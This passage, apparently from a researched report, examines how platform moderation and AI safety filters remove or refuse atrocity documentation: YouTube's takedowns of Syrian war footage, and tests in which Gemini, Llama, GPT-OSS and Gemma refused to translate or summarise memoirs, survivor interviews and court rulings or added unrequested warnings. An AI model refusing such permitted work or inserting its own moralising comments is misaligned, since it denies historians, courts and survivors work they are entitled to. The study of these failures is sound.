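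The study also has smaller problems. Mittal used DeepSeek-V3.1 to classify the rules and called it external to the models under test, although it was one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its classifications, so the choice of classifier probably did not change the overall results. Mittal also acknowledges that the questions may have pushed models towards firmer commitments than they otherwise would have made. All four models are now well behind the current ones.

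Other researchers test whether models follow their developers' published rules, which is closer to what a historian needs to know. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for several companies, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test suite. To test a documentary exception directly, a researcher could submit the same page of testimony twice, once alone and once with its archive label and the reason for the request. If the model refused both times, it would not be applying the exception.

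## Removals of war-crimes footage from online platforms

In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist and other objectionable videos. Within months YouTube had closed many of the channels on which Syrians were publishing footage of their civil war. Archivists have tracked missing videos ever since, so there is a much longer record of how automated rules treat atrocity documentation on platforms than in AI models.

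### The Syrian channels

In 2017, governments were pressing YouTube to remove Islamic State propaganda quickly. That August, the company reported in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* that over 75% of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the previous month came down before anyone had flagged them. Its new software had more than doubled the number of such removals. YouTube acknowledged that its tools "aren't perfect", but considered them more accurate than people in many cases.

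*Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib et al., 2019) explains that a company trains its detection software on videos it has labelled as extremist, such as a large set of Islamic State videos. A local news group's footage of an airstrike may contain Arabic speech, explosions and bodies, as that propaganda does. *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media* (Kayyali, 2022) says that YouTube wrongly deleted videos because they came from the region or were in Arabic. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell which features the software reacted to because YouTube did not show them its training data.

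The best early count comes from Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive in 2014 to copy and verify footage of the war. He reviewed about 900 groups and individuals and found that YouTube had shut some 180 channels since June, according to *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017), an Associated Press report published by Arab News. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* gives 900 as the number of groups and individuals shut down, probably mistaking the number he reviewed for the number YouTube closed.

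Closing a channel removes everything on it, including videos that break no rule. In July, the operators of the Shaam News Network found a message saying that their channel, which held nearly 400,000 videos, no longer existed. YouTube reinstated it, closed it again and then reopened it. By mid-September the Syrian Archive had recovered about 20 channels with a total of about 400,000 videos, while another 150,000 videos awaited a decision. If Shaam's channel was one of the 20, it accounted for nearly all the recovered videos, and the totals from that summer depend heavily on what happened to a few large channels.

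In December 2017 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, wrote that the company had removed over 150,000 videos for violent extremism since June. The Syrian Archive alone had recovered more than twice that many. The most likely explanation is that YouTube's figure left out videos that disappeared when their channels were closed.

YouTube told the Associated Press that human experts reviewed what its software flagged, and that these experts were right the vast majority of the time. If so, people approved many of the mistaken closures, much as a person following Facebook's rules had removed the napalm photograph the year before.

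Some channel closures could hardly have protected any viewers. The Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian human rights group, also lost its channel, according to WITNESS (2017), an organisation that helps people use video to document abuses. The Center had restricted access to the channel since 2014, after YouTube warned it about graphic content. It was using the site mainly to store videos, and it decided to set up its own storage.

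The Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos by March 2021, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021).

### How archivists count missing videos

The Syrian Archive identifies accounts that post footage of abuses, downloads their posts, and keeps a list of the original links. A script tries every link once a month, and the Archive counts videos that no longer load as unavailable. It divides the number of unavailable videos by the number saved to calculate the share lost. Its parent organisation, Mnemonic, uses the same method for a Yemeni collection.

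The main counts of YouTube removals appear in work by Al Jaloud and colleagues, a June 2020 Taipei Times article, AFP's report, and Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020).

| Date | Collection | Videos unavailable | Share of saved videos | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Syria | 206,077 | – | Al Jaloud and colleagues |
| May 2020 | Syria | More than 350,000 | About 20% | Taipei Times |
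| June 2020 | Syria | 361,061 of 1,748,358 | 21% | Human Rights Watch |
| June 2020 | Yemen | 61,236 of 444,199 | 14% | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2021 | Syria | – | Almost 25% | AFP |

The 2019 count includes 381 videos of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical sites. One showed government forces shelling a hospital in the town of Tafas in 2012 while staff and patients were inside.

A dead link does not show who removed the video. The uploader may have deleted it, made it private or closed the account, perhaps out of fear of arrest. In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State posted an aerial video on its YouTube channel, with a caption identifying the target as a car-bomb factory near Mosul. An Iraqi man, Bassim Razzo, recognised his home and his brother's. The strike had killed four members of his family. The coalition took the video down in November 2016, after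 a journalist asked about it, but the journalists had kept a copy. In January 2017 the coalition began removing all its airstrike videos. Anyone checking links monthly would count these the same way as videos that YouTube's software had deleted.

The method also misses videos that disappeared before the Archive saved a copy. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos of all kinds. Its automated systems flagged 93% of them, and YouTube removed about half of those before anyone had watched them. The current count also excludes videos that have since been restored, even if they were offline for a year. The Archive could not check Facebook at all, because Facebook restricts outside researchers' access to its data.

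Changes in the share of unavailable videos are better evidence of removals by the platform than the share itself. The unavailable share of the Syrian collection rose from 13% to 20% in the first months of 2020. Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the Archive, called this a rough doubling, though it is an increase of about half. On 16 March, YouTube had announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review because the pandemic had left its offices short of staff. It acknowledged that it was removing more material that might not break its rules. There is no obvious reason why thousands of Syrian uploaders would have begun deleting their own videos in the same months.

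In April 2020, Human Rights Watch staff tried 5,396 links to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts that its reports had cited since 2007 as evidence of abuses, and 619 of them (11%) no longer worked. The organisation sometimes describes all 619 as removed, but it acknowledges that users may have deleted them or made them private. The error messages seldom gave a reason.

The lower figure is compatible with the Syrian Archive's, because Human Rights Watch's links came from many countries and three platforms. The Archive had also found a lower loss for tweets, about 12%. Losing a cited link also prevents readers from checking the evidence for a published accusation. Human Rights Watch sent the dead links to the companies and asked for access to the material. Google had not replied by the time of publication, and Facebook sent a brief email that left most of the questions unanswered.

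### A low error rate can hide a high loss

No major platform published its error rate in 2019, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues. Even a published average might have hidden how often war footage was wrongly removed.

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 videos. Of these, 10,000 are prohibited, 5,000 are permitted atrocity documentation, and 985,000 are ordinary permitted videos.

| Kind of upload | Number | Share removed | Number removed |
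| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Atrocity documentation | 5,000 | 30% | 1,500 |
| Everything else | 985,000 | 0.1% | 985 |
| All uploads | 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 11,985 |

The filter wrongly removes 1,500 + 985 = 2,485 of 990,000 permitted videos, an error rate of 0.25%. For documentation, the error rate is 30%, about 120 times the overall rate. Documentation accounts for 60% of the wrong removals, but its losses barely affect the average because it makes up only 0.5% of the permitted uploads.

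About four in five removals in the example are correct, but a Syrian archivist could still honestly complain that the system is destroying the record of the war.

The overall error rate can also improve without helping the archivist. If engineers eliminated every mistake on ordinary videos, it would fall from 0.25% to 0.15%, but the filter would still remove 1,500 pieces of documentation. To find the problem, the company would have to measure errors on documentation separately. It could do this by testing a new filter on a collection that archivists have already verified before deploying it.

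The 30% is invented, and the Syrian Archive's 21% is not a real-world equivalent, since some uploaders delete their own videos and some of the footage may break a platform's rules. But the example shows that a platform cannot answer the Archive's complaint by pointing to a low overall error rate.

### Online video in court

In August 2017, while the Syrian channels were being removed, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in Libya's Al-Saiqa Brigade. Its *Warrant of Arrest* (2017) accuses him of killing 33 people, or ordering their killing, in seven incidents in or near Benghazi. For each incident, it describes a video posted on social media. In the last video, al-Werfalli reads from a document and then orders 20 hooded prisoners to be shot in groups.

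The judges also relied on witness interviews, the brigade's internal orders and reports by outside organisations, but the videos made the case move quickly. The last one went online on 23 July, and the prosecutor applied for a warrant nine days later. Human Rights Watch points out that this was unusual, because investigators were following the killings as they happened and could save the footage. The court more often begins work years after a crime, by which time a platform may have deleted the videos.

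A warrant requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the person committed the crime. No trial tested these videos against a stricter standard. The court ended the case in June 2022 after establishing that al-Werfalli was dead, according to AFP's *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case* (2022).

Swedish prosecutors used online video as evidence against Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel charged over the execution of seven captured soldiers in 2012. *The New York Times* had published a video that showed him taking part. Sakhanh said a court had sentenced the prisoners to death after a lengthy trial. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, found YouTube videos of the battle in which the rebels captured the soldiers, and obtained the exact upload times from the company, along with data from the rebel group's deleted Facebook account. Together these showed that no more than 48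 hours had passed between the capture and the killings, too little time for the trial Sakhanh described. In 2017 the Swedish court sentenced him to life in prison.

The videos of the battle mattered because of their dates rather than any gruesome content. If YouTube had closed the channel over one execution video, it would have removed such footage too. The case also shows that evidence can still be recovered from a deleted account when the company keeps the data and a national prosecutor can demand it. International investigators lack that power, so they have more to gain from the digital lockers that archivists have proposed.

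Attorps told The Intercept that takedowns worried him as a prosecutor but that, as a citizen, he was "a bit relieved", because the footage can disturb people and serve as propaganda. Some of the videos of al-Werfalli came from his own unit. Platforms have good reason to remove such videos from public view, as long as somebody keeps a copy.

It is hard to say how many cases the removals have damaged. Investigators have mostly warned about what could happen, and archivists had often saved a copy of the footage. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates using public online material, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 airstrike in Yemen that had reportedly killed at least 55 civilians. It showed the bomb falling and dead children on the ground. The video had been online for years but vanished the day after he shared the link with a colleague. YouTube did not give him a copy, and he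 learned only in 2020 that the archiving group Mnemonic had one.

Ordinary people can also need such footage. When Imad, a Syrian pharmacist whose story appears in the BBC's *AI* (2023), applied for asylum, he had to prove that he was at the scene of a barrel-bomb attack in Aleppo. He was sure that television crews had filmed his pharmacy, but the link led to a deleted video. Mnemonic later turned out to have saved three videos of the attack.

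### Blocking the same file everywhere

The larger platforms also help each other remove videos. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share a database of hashes, short strings that each identify a file. When one company classifies a video as terrorist content, it can add the hash, and other members can block the same file before it appears on their sites. The database held more than 300,000 hashes by July 2020. One of its categories is "Graphic Violence Against Defenseless People", which would fit many execution videos.

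Matching uploads against a database of known files works well against people who repost the same propaganda thousands of times. But the result is the same whether a human rights group or an Islamic State supporter uploads the file. Human Rights Watch says that people can avoid a match by shortening the video, speeding it up or inserting extra context. The database is therefore most effective against the unaltered original, which is the version investigators want to preserve.

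Mistakes also spread from one company to others. Each company can decide what to do about a match, but smaller ones may lack the staff to review matches and are likely to remove the files automatically. Human rights groups cannot inspect the database for documentation that a company added by mistake.

### Appeals and restoration

Platforms can correct a wrong removal if someone appeals, but few people do. In the first three months of 2020, Facebook removed 25.5 million posts for graphic violence, according to figures Human Rights Watch compiled. Users appealed 479,700 of these removals, about 2%, and Facebook restored a quarter of those posts. People who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't, so the appeals don't show what share of all removals were mistakes.

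Of the posts it had removed as terrorist propaganda, Facebook restored 22,900 after an appeal and 199,200 without one. At least in this category, the company found most of the mistakes it corrected without an appeal. In the invented example above, if 2% of the uploaders who lost documentation appealed and all of them succeeded, the platform would restore 30 videos and leave 1,470 offline.

People in war zones have particular trouble appealing removals. The uploader may be dead, in prison, or locked out of the email address behind the account. Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen-journalist, filled a YouTube page with videos of airstrikes and of jihadists taking territory. Islamic State executed him for this work when he was 21. Three years later, in 2017, YouTube's software erased the page, and the company could not restore it because its owner was dead. Requiring the owner to appeal is sensible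 for most accounts, since it stops strangers from restoring what somebody chose to delete, but it makes the removal permanent when the owner has been killed.

Outside attention is often more effective than an appeal at getting removed videos restored. In 2020 YouTube deleted more than a dozen videos by Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist in Idlib who had filmed protests and attacks by government forces. He had not used the company's appeals process. After the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, YouTube said it had made a mistake and restored 17 videos.

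Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist, filmed the bodies of at least 17 people near Kyiv, where Russian troops had shot civilians trying to flee. He wanted to counter Russian claims that such killings were fake, but Facebook and Instagram removed his posts. In 2023, BBC reporters used dummy accounts to upload four of his videos to Instagram and YouTube. Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube limited the same three to adults, then removed them about ten minutes later. When the reporters tried again, the videos would not upload. The reporters appealed on the grounds that the footage contained evidence of war crimes, but the appeal failed.

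Four videos are too few to estimate an error rate, and an established news organisation could have fared better than a dummy account, which has no history of journalism that might persuade a reviewer. But a witness who has just opened an account is in much the same position as the BBC's reporters were. Both companies said that they could keep graphic war footage online for adults if it was in the public interest. YouTube did so for only the first ten minutes.

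Meta was still making similar mistakes in 2026. In January, Iranian security forces killed many people while suppressing nationwide protests, and the authorities cut off internet access. In February, two Instagram users posted videos of severely injured and apparently dead people, one from a Tehran hospital and the other from morgues in Mashhad. Both began their captions with a warning in Farsi and gave the place and date. The user who posted the morgue video hoped to help people searching for a relative's body.

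Meta removed both videos and restored them only after the Oversight Board raised the users' appeals with the company. Meta then put them behind warning screens and limited them to adults. It said it changed its mind because the captions raised awareness and the bodies were in bags in a medical setting, both of which were already true when it removed the videos. The Board published its decision on 1 September, about half a year after the posts, too late for a family looking for a body in February. The decision also sets no precedent, because the Board issues only a short summary when Meta has already admitted its error.

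These cases became known because a news organisation or the Board took an interest in them, so they are weak evidence of how often Meta or YouTube judges such posts correctly. But in these cases the companies' own reviewers recognised the footage as permitted when someone made them review it again.

### Rules about people and organisations

Platforms remove many posts under rules that have little to do with gore, such as Meta's Dangerous Organisations and Individuals policy, which bans support for terrorist and other violent groups. American companies rely on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations when they write such rules, so the rules apply most often to posts from places where a listed group fights or governs.

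In June 2026 the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh released *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026), a study of 3,520 complaints about Meta that the group had received between 2021 and 2025 (7amleh, *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms*, 2026). Anadolu Agency reported on the study in August (*Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, 2026). Where Meta gave a reason for a restriction, it cited its policy on dangerous organisations in 57% of cases, and in 71% of those involving journalists. About a third of the complaints concerned suspended accounts. 7amleh submitted 2,828 appeals for users, and Meta left nearly half of them unanswered.

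The figure for unanswered appeals is the most useful here, because 7amleh knows which appeals it sent and which received replies. The other percentages describe only people who thought Meta had wronged them and knew where to complain, so they cannot show what share of Palestinian posts Meta restricts. They also cover every kind of restriction, from reduced reach to blocked livestreams, so they do not measure how much war footage was lost. Cristiano argues that isolated mistakes cannot explain the whole pattern, but does not conclude that Meta set out to censor individual users.

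Posts by a group listed as terrorist can contain evidence against its enemies. Islamic State accounts sometimes published footage of places that the American-led coalition had bombed. Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes, used that footage to learn what had happened in areas it could not visit, and saved copies before the platforms removed it. At least once, the coalition asked Airwars for a deleted Islamic State video that showed the harm from a coalition strike.

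Age checks limit who can see footage without removing it. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to keep some violent material away from children. Within days, X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from British users who had not proved their age. One of the posts on X showed a man in Gaza searching rubble for the bodies of his family, though no bodies were visible. This was a much milder restriction than a takedown because adults could still see such posts if they completed a check, but those who did not want to hand over identification got the version meant for children.

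YouTube's removal of three Palestinian human rights groups' channels in October 2025 is a different kind of case. The channels of Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights held more than 700 videos, including survivors' testimony and an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. The blog post *Youtube’s Erasure of Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations*, which draws on reporting by The Intercept and others, attributes the removal to American sanctions on groups that had cooperated with the International Criminal Court's investigation of Israelis.

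By that account, YouTube acted because of who owned the channels, so it had to remove even a calm interview with a witness along with any footage of bodies. Neither a more accurate filter nor a caption explaining the videos' educational purpose would have prevented their removal. The groups would need the American government to lift the sanctions or permit an exception.

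## Tests of AI filters on real testimony and memoirs

Few researchers have measured how much of a written record an AI system fails to process, though archivists have counted missing videos since 2017. Tekgürler ran the most detailed test, using the memoir of Osman Agha of Timișoara, an Ottoman subject who spent 11 years as a prisoner in Austria during the wars of 1683 to 1699. The memoir, which Osman finished in 1724, describes battles, beatings, love affairs and an escape across Austria in disguise.

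The memoir is well suited to a test. Scholars had already published English and German translations, so Tekgürler could check Gemini's output against them. Nobody seems to have built software for translating Ottoman Turkish into English, and some historians of the empire already use general models for this. Osman died long ago, so the test did not send a living victim's words to a company's servers.

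### Two passes through the memoir

Tekgürler adapted sample code from Google to have Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, translate the 755 Ottoman sentences one at a time, and saved each reply with its safety scores. On the first pass, Gemini left 208 sentences untranslated. Models sometimes fail to answer for no clear reason, so Tekgürler sent those 208 again. Gemini translated 34 of them, leaving 174 untranslated, or 23% of the total.

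Ottoman Turkish is an extinct language with little digital text, so the filter might have handled it badly. To check this, Tekgürler ran the same test on the 1954 German translation. After two passes, safety flags still blocked 327 of its 1,699 sentences (19%). Models are trained on a great deal of German, so the rarity of Ottoman Turkish cannot explain most of the loss.

The 23% figure is cautious because Tekgürler counted only sentences that failed twice. A historian who ran the script once would have lost more than a quarter of the sentences. The historian would also have had good reason to choose Gemini 1.5, since only Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher among the models tested on a standard measure of overlap with the published English translation.

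The paper's abstract gives a range of 14% to 23%, but neither experiment above produced 14%. The lower figure probably comes from other runs. An earlier conference abstract, Tekgürler's *Semantics of Empire* (2024), reports that Gemini blocked between 14% and 20% "in different passes", and it also lists the same 174 sentences blocked twice. The share lost evidently varied considerably between runs, so 23% is best read as approximate.

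### What the filters flagged

Gemini's adjustable filters covered four categories of harm, none of which was violence. The filters could therefore block a sentence about a beating only if it scored under one of those four categories. The table adds up Tekgürler's counts for each category, using the definitions in Google's documentation. The counts overlap because many sentences triggered more than one category.

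| Category | What it covers | Ottoman blocks (of 174) | German blocks (of 327) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | Threats, bullying or abuse aimed at another individual | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Hate speech | Harmful comments about a person's identity | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts and other lewd content | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Dangerous content | Promoting or enabling harmful goods, services or activities | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

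The filter seems to have treated descriptions of violence as harassment. Osman describes people who threatened and beat him, but he does not threaten or bully anyone in his memoir, so most of the harassment blocks look like false positives under Google's definition.

The sexual category is different because it includes any reference to a sexual act. Gemini flagged 36 Ottoman sentences and 110 German ones only as sexually explicit. Excluding them lowers the share of the text lost from 23% to 18% in Ottoman and from 19% to 13% in German. Some of these sentences may describe sexual violence, but others describe Osman's love affairs, so the 23% and 19% figures overstate how much of his account of the war was lost.

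Tekgürler calls the pattern of blocks in the two languages broadly similar. That is fair for most categories, but sexual content accounts for a third of the German blocks and only a fifth of the Ottoman ones. The German translators may have used plainer words, or the filter may have recognised more of the German vocabulary. The two texts also divide into sentences differently, so they are hard to compare exactly.

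The blocks were not randomly distributed through the story. Sentences flagged for a combination of hate speech, dangerous content and harassment are most common near the beginning, when Osman falls into captivity, and near the end, when he escapes. Flags for sexual content cluster in the part about his relationship with a widowed Austrian noblewoman. Flags for harassment, alone or with hate speech, appear throughout.

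### Scores for individual sentences

The filter scored every sentence for probability and severity in each category. In an example Tekgürler prints, the filter blocked a sentence that scored 0.77 for the probability of sexual content and 0.82 for its severity. It labelled the same sentence's 0.46 probability of harassment negligible.

Among the flagged sentences, the two scores were strongly correlated (0.91 for the Ottoman sentences and 0.94 for the German ones). The second score therefore added little, though in principle it could have distinguished grim but harmless passages from dangerous ones.

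One sentence, in which a man beats Osman and sends him to a blacksmith's workshop for shackles and then to jail, triggered all four categories. The filter gave it a severity score of 0.64 for sexual content, probably because of the word *kerhâne*, which means a place of work in Ottoman Turkish but a brothel in modern Turkish. When Tekgürler switched off the filters, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge". Unlike the model, the filter apparently could not work out the word's meaning from the rest of the sentence.

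In another sentence, Osman accuses a man of violating a young woman, who now fears she is pregnant. The filter rated the sentence as highly severe sexual content, with a score of 0.87. Tekgürler argues that sexual assault is not sexually explicit content. Most readers would agree, but Google's definition covers references to sexual acts, so the filter may have been applying the category as written. If so, Google would have to change the definition, because a more accurate classifier would still flag the sentence.

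In the sentence closest to atrocity documentation, Austrian officers shoot some of their own soldiers who are robbing and murdering Muslims, but cannot stop the rest. Gemini flagged the sentence for hate speech and harassment. It rated both low in severity (0.36 and 0.28) but put the probability of each above 0.6, which was enough to block the sentence.

At the loosest threshold short of switching the filters off, Google's cloud service blocks a text only if its probability or severity score is high. The sentence about the officers would probably have passed, since its severity was low and its probability was apparently in the middle range. The filter would still have blocked the accusation of rape because of its severity score. A historian who loosened the filters to recover accounts of killings could therefore still have lost accounts of sexual violence, which are often part of the same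 testimony.

Even with the filters off, Gemini refused to translate a sexual passage that gave a girl's age as 15, but it translated the passage when Tekgürler changed the age to 20. It also refused to translate a short sentence that Tekgürler wrote in Turkish, in which a 15-year-old girl reports that she has been sexually assaulted. Google has strong reasons to block sexual material about children in every setting, but this sentence contains none, and a child might need to say it to a police officer who speaks another language.

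### The chance that a passage survives whole

A loss of 23% may sound tolerable to someone who wants the gist of a book. Historians usually work with passages, however, and a passage can lose its meaning with one sentence missing. If each sentence has a 23% chance of being blocked, and the blocks are independent of one another, the chance that a ten-sentence passage comes through whole is

(1 − 0.23)¹⁰ ≈ 0.07.

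About 7% of passages would remain intact, and the average passage would lose two or three sentences. With one pass instead of two, only 4% would remain intact.

The blocked sentences in Osman's memoir cluster, so they are not independent. If a filter blocks half the sentences in the violent quarter of a book and 14% of the rest, the overall block rate is still 23%.

| Part of the book | Block rate per sentence | Ten-sentence passages that survive whole |
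| --- | --- | --- |
| All parts alike | 23% | 7% |
| Calm part (three quarters) | 14% | 22% |
| Violent part (one quarter) | 50% | 0.1% |

In this invented case, about 17% of all passages survive, more than twice as many as before, but almost all of them are calm. The clustering helps a reader who wants to know what Osman ate and where he travelled, but it leaves almost no complete passages about how his captors treated prisoners.

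Sending longer passages would give the filter more context, which might reduce its mistakes, but each mistaken block would then remove the whole longer passage. Tekgürler's method left only small gaps but gave the filter hardly any context.

### Interviews with gunshot survivors

Zhu and colleagues tested models on interviews with 21 survivors of gun violence rather than of a historical atrocity. An anthropologist conducted the interviews between 2013 and 2015 with men who had been admitted to a hospital for violent injuries. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the transcripts average 11,500 words.

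The researchers used two of Meta's 2024 Llama models, with about one billion and eight billion parameters. In most runs, they split the interviews into excerpts of about a paragraph and asked the model to list the themes in each. The refusal rate averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so it depended heavily on how the researchers divided the text and worded the prompt.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues searched the refusals for keywords. Besides the graphic accounts of being shot, the refusals cited profanity, sex and race, and in some cases the models declined "to sexualize or objectify survivors". The original study had set out to investigate sex and race, among other subjects. The keyword counts are approximate, because one refusal could fall into several groups and a model's stated reason for refusing may not be the actual cause.

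The models left out up to 65% of what some of the men had said, yet the best runs still found all 11 of the main themes that human readers had identified. A man who talks for an hour about his neighbourhood will mention violence there many times, so a model can miss half the excerpts and still list "community violence". Specific details usually aren't repeated, so if a translation omits the only sentence in which a witness names the man who gave an order, the name is lost.

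The three human readers, all women, also had to read every account of a shooting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such reading carries an emotional burden, but the women finished labelling the material in about 35 hours between them.

### Court rulings and newer models

The closest test of newer models comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings describe rape, child abuse and assault in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, turned 100 passages from public rulings into 5,200 requests in German, French, Italian and English. They sent each request three times to five models whose weights anyone can download.

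The tests counted warnings as well as refusals. A model that translates a passage but adds that it describes "a horrific act" has put its own comment into a legal document, which court staff can see as an attempt to influence their judgement.

| Model | Developer | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Translations with a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
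| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 0% | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 0% | 0.2% | 26.5% |

These rates are far below Zhu and colleagues' 44%, even though the passages are probably harsher. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Llama 3.3 is much larger than the models that refused so many of the gunshot interviews, though it belongs to the same family. The earlier models' small size and the slang and slurs in the interviews may explain a good part of the gap.

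Newer models did not always refuse less. GPT-OSS came out after Llama 3.3 and refused twice as many summary requests. Gemma 4, the only 2026 model of the five, refused almost no requests but added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. Qwen3, a Chinese model, refused nothing and added no warnings, but the documents were about Swiss crimes, so this result does not show how a Chinese model would handle a document about Tiananmen Square.

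Wuhrmann and colleagues chose the passages for their severity, so the rates apply to hard cases rather than a court's ordinary work. They had ranked 648 passages, and refusals and warnings on summaries were rare outside the most severe hundred or so. Sexual offences or crimes involving children make up 89% of the set and physical violence only 11%, so the results are more relevant to testimony about wartime rape than about shootings. Some mainstream models were also stricter than the table suggests. The researchers used a model with weak safeguards to translate the passages because most of the others would not translate certain ones.

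Several details would matter to a historian:

- **The language of the output.** Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of translations into German.
- **The language of the instruction.** Both Llama and GPT-OSS refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing text than when it was in the language of the translation.
- **Chance.** The same request could fail once and succeed the next time. About 27% of the variation in results came from this randomness, so it is worth asking again, as Tekgürler did.
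- **Context.** One sentence telling Llama that it was an assistant at the court roughly halved its refusals. A much longer instruction that expressly allowed disturbing content mainly reduced the warnings.

The result on context is encouraging for archives, which could easily add such a sentence, but it is preliminary. The researchers tried each wording once, on 500 requests to a single model. In the gunshot study, telling the models that they were anthropologists did not prevent the refusals.

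A model can also soften a passage by translating all of it but making the violence milder, which refusal and warning rates do not measure. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure softening but dropped the attempt because the three models they used as judges did not agree on which outputs were softened. Qwen3's translations may be faithful, but its zeros in the table are not enough to show that they are.

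Warnings are also inconsistent when users ask about atrocities instead of submitting documents. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot) with questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Between 40% and 50% of ChatGPT's answers included a moralising statement, and even on the same topic some answers had one and others didn't. Bard moralised in more than 80% of its answers to English prompts about particular atrocities against Poles, but about a quarter as often when the prompts were in Russian. A student comparing the answers might conclude that some massacres deserved more condemnation than others, even though the difference came from the language of the question.

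### Looser filters and changes in training

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Osman Agha test on a 2026 model, or a comparable count for slave narratives or Holocaust testimony. Individual historians have, however, reported transcriptions that stopped partway. Repeating the test would take little work, because the sentences that Gemini 1.5 blocked are known and the results can be checked against published translations.

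Such a repeat would run under different settings. Google's developer service used to block anything with a medium or higher probability of harm by default, but its adjustable filters are now off unless a developer turns them on. The filter that wrongly flagged the sentence about the blacksmith's workshop as sexual would therefore no longer run by default. If a developer turns the filters on, a blocked request now returns an error with a code, according to Google. That is harder to overlook than an empty reply, though a script can still skip it.

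Turning off a filter does not change what the model has learned to refuse. In 2025 Jack Darcy, a developer in Australia, was building an app in which survivors of sexual violence could write down what had happened to them. Gemini turned their accounts into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that the filter settings appeared to stop working after Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A forum post about the app, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, says that it had worked until the update. This is one developer's complaint, without a count of failures, but it shows how a change by Google could disrupt a service that had switched its filters off.

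People who study current wars met similar obstacles earlier. The GDELT Project, which analyses news coverage from around the world, tried to have models summarise reporting on Gaza when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. According to its *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis*, the major commercial models at first would not summarise anything related to events there. OpenAI relaxed its restrictions after intense public interest, but Bard continued to refuse. Such interest can get a rule changed, but it is unlikely to help someone studying a little-known war.

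The project also found that models refused to translate some news articles. Its paper *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* argues that models most often refused coverage of discrimination, indigenous peoples and non-Western religions, and that the translated news therefore made the world look better than it was. That would be the same kind of distortion as in the invented book above, where only the calm passages survive.

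More recent figures suggest that models rarely refuse neutral text on sensitive subjects. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues, asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat them, and ran them through OpenAI's separate content filter. Between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts were refused or flagged, depending on the system, and GPT-5 had lower rates than the older GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Encyclopaedia articles are much milder than survivors' accounts, so testimony would probably be refused or flagged at least as often.

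Dai and colleagues repeated the test every two weeks, so they could see changes that no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more texts about Israel, even though OpenAI had already replaced it with GPT-5. A researcher using GPT-4.1 to translate a long record of the conflict there might have found that it now refused passages like those it had accepted in July.

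## Audits of refusals across many AI models

The tests on memoirs, interviews and court rulings each counted refusals by five models or fewer. Other researchers have put a shared set of questions, mostly about politics, to ten or more models. Because of that focus, their audits give only indirect evidence about refusals involving atrocity documentation.

### How an audit works

An auditor writes a fixed set of prompts, sends each one to every model, and has a judge label the replies. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of replies that the judge labels as refusals.

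Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. When Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles, the models refused a few per cent of the time. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that ten models refused more than 90% of requests to justify, or write a satirical poem about, violence against political authorities. Neither figure predicts how often a model would refuse to translate a deposition.

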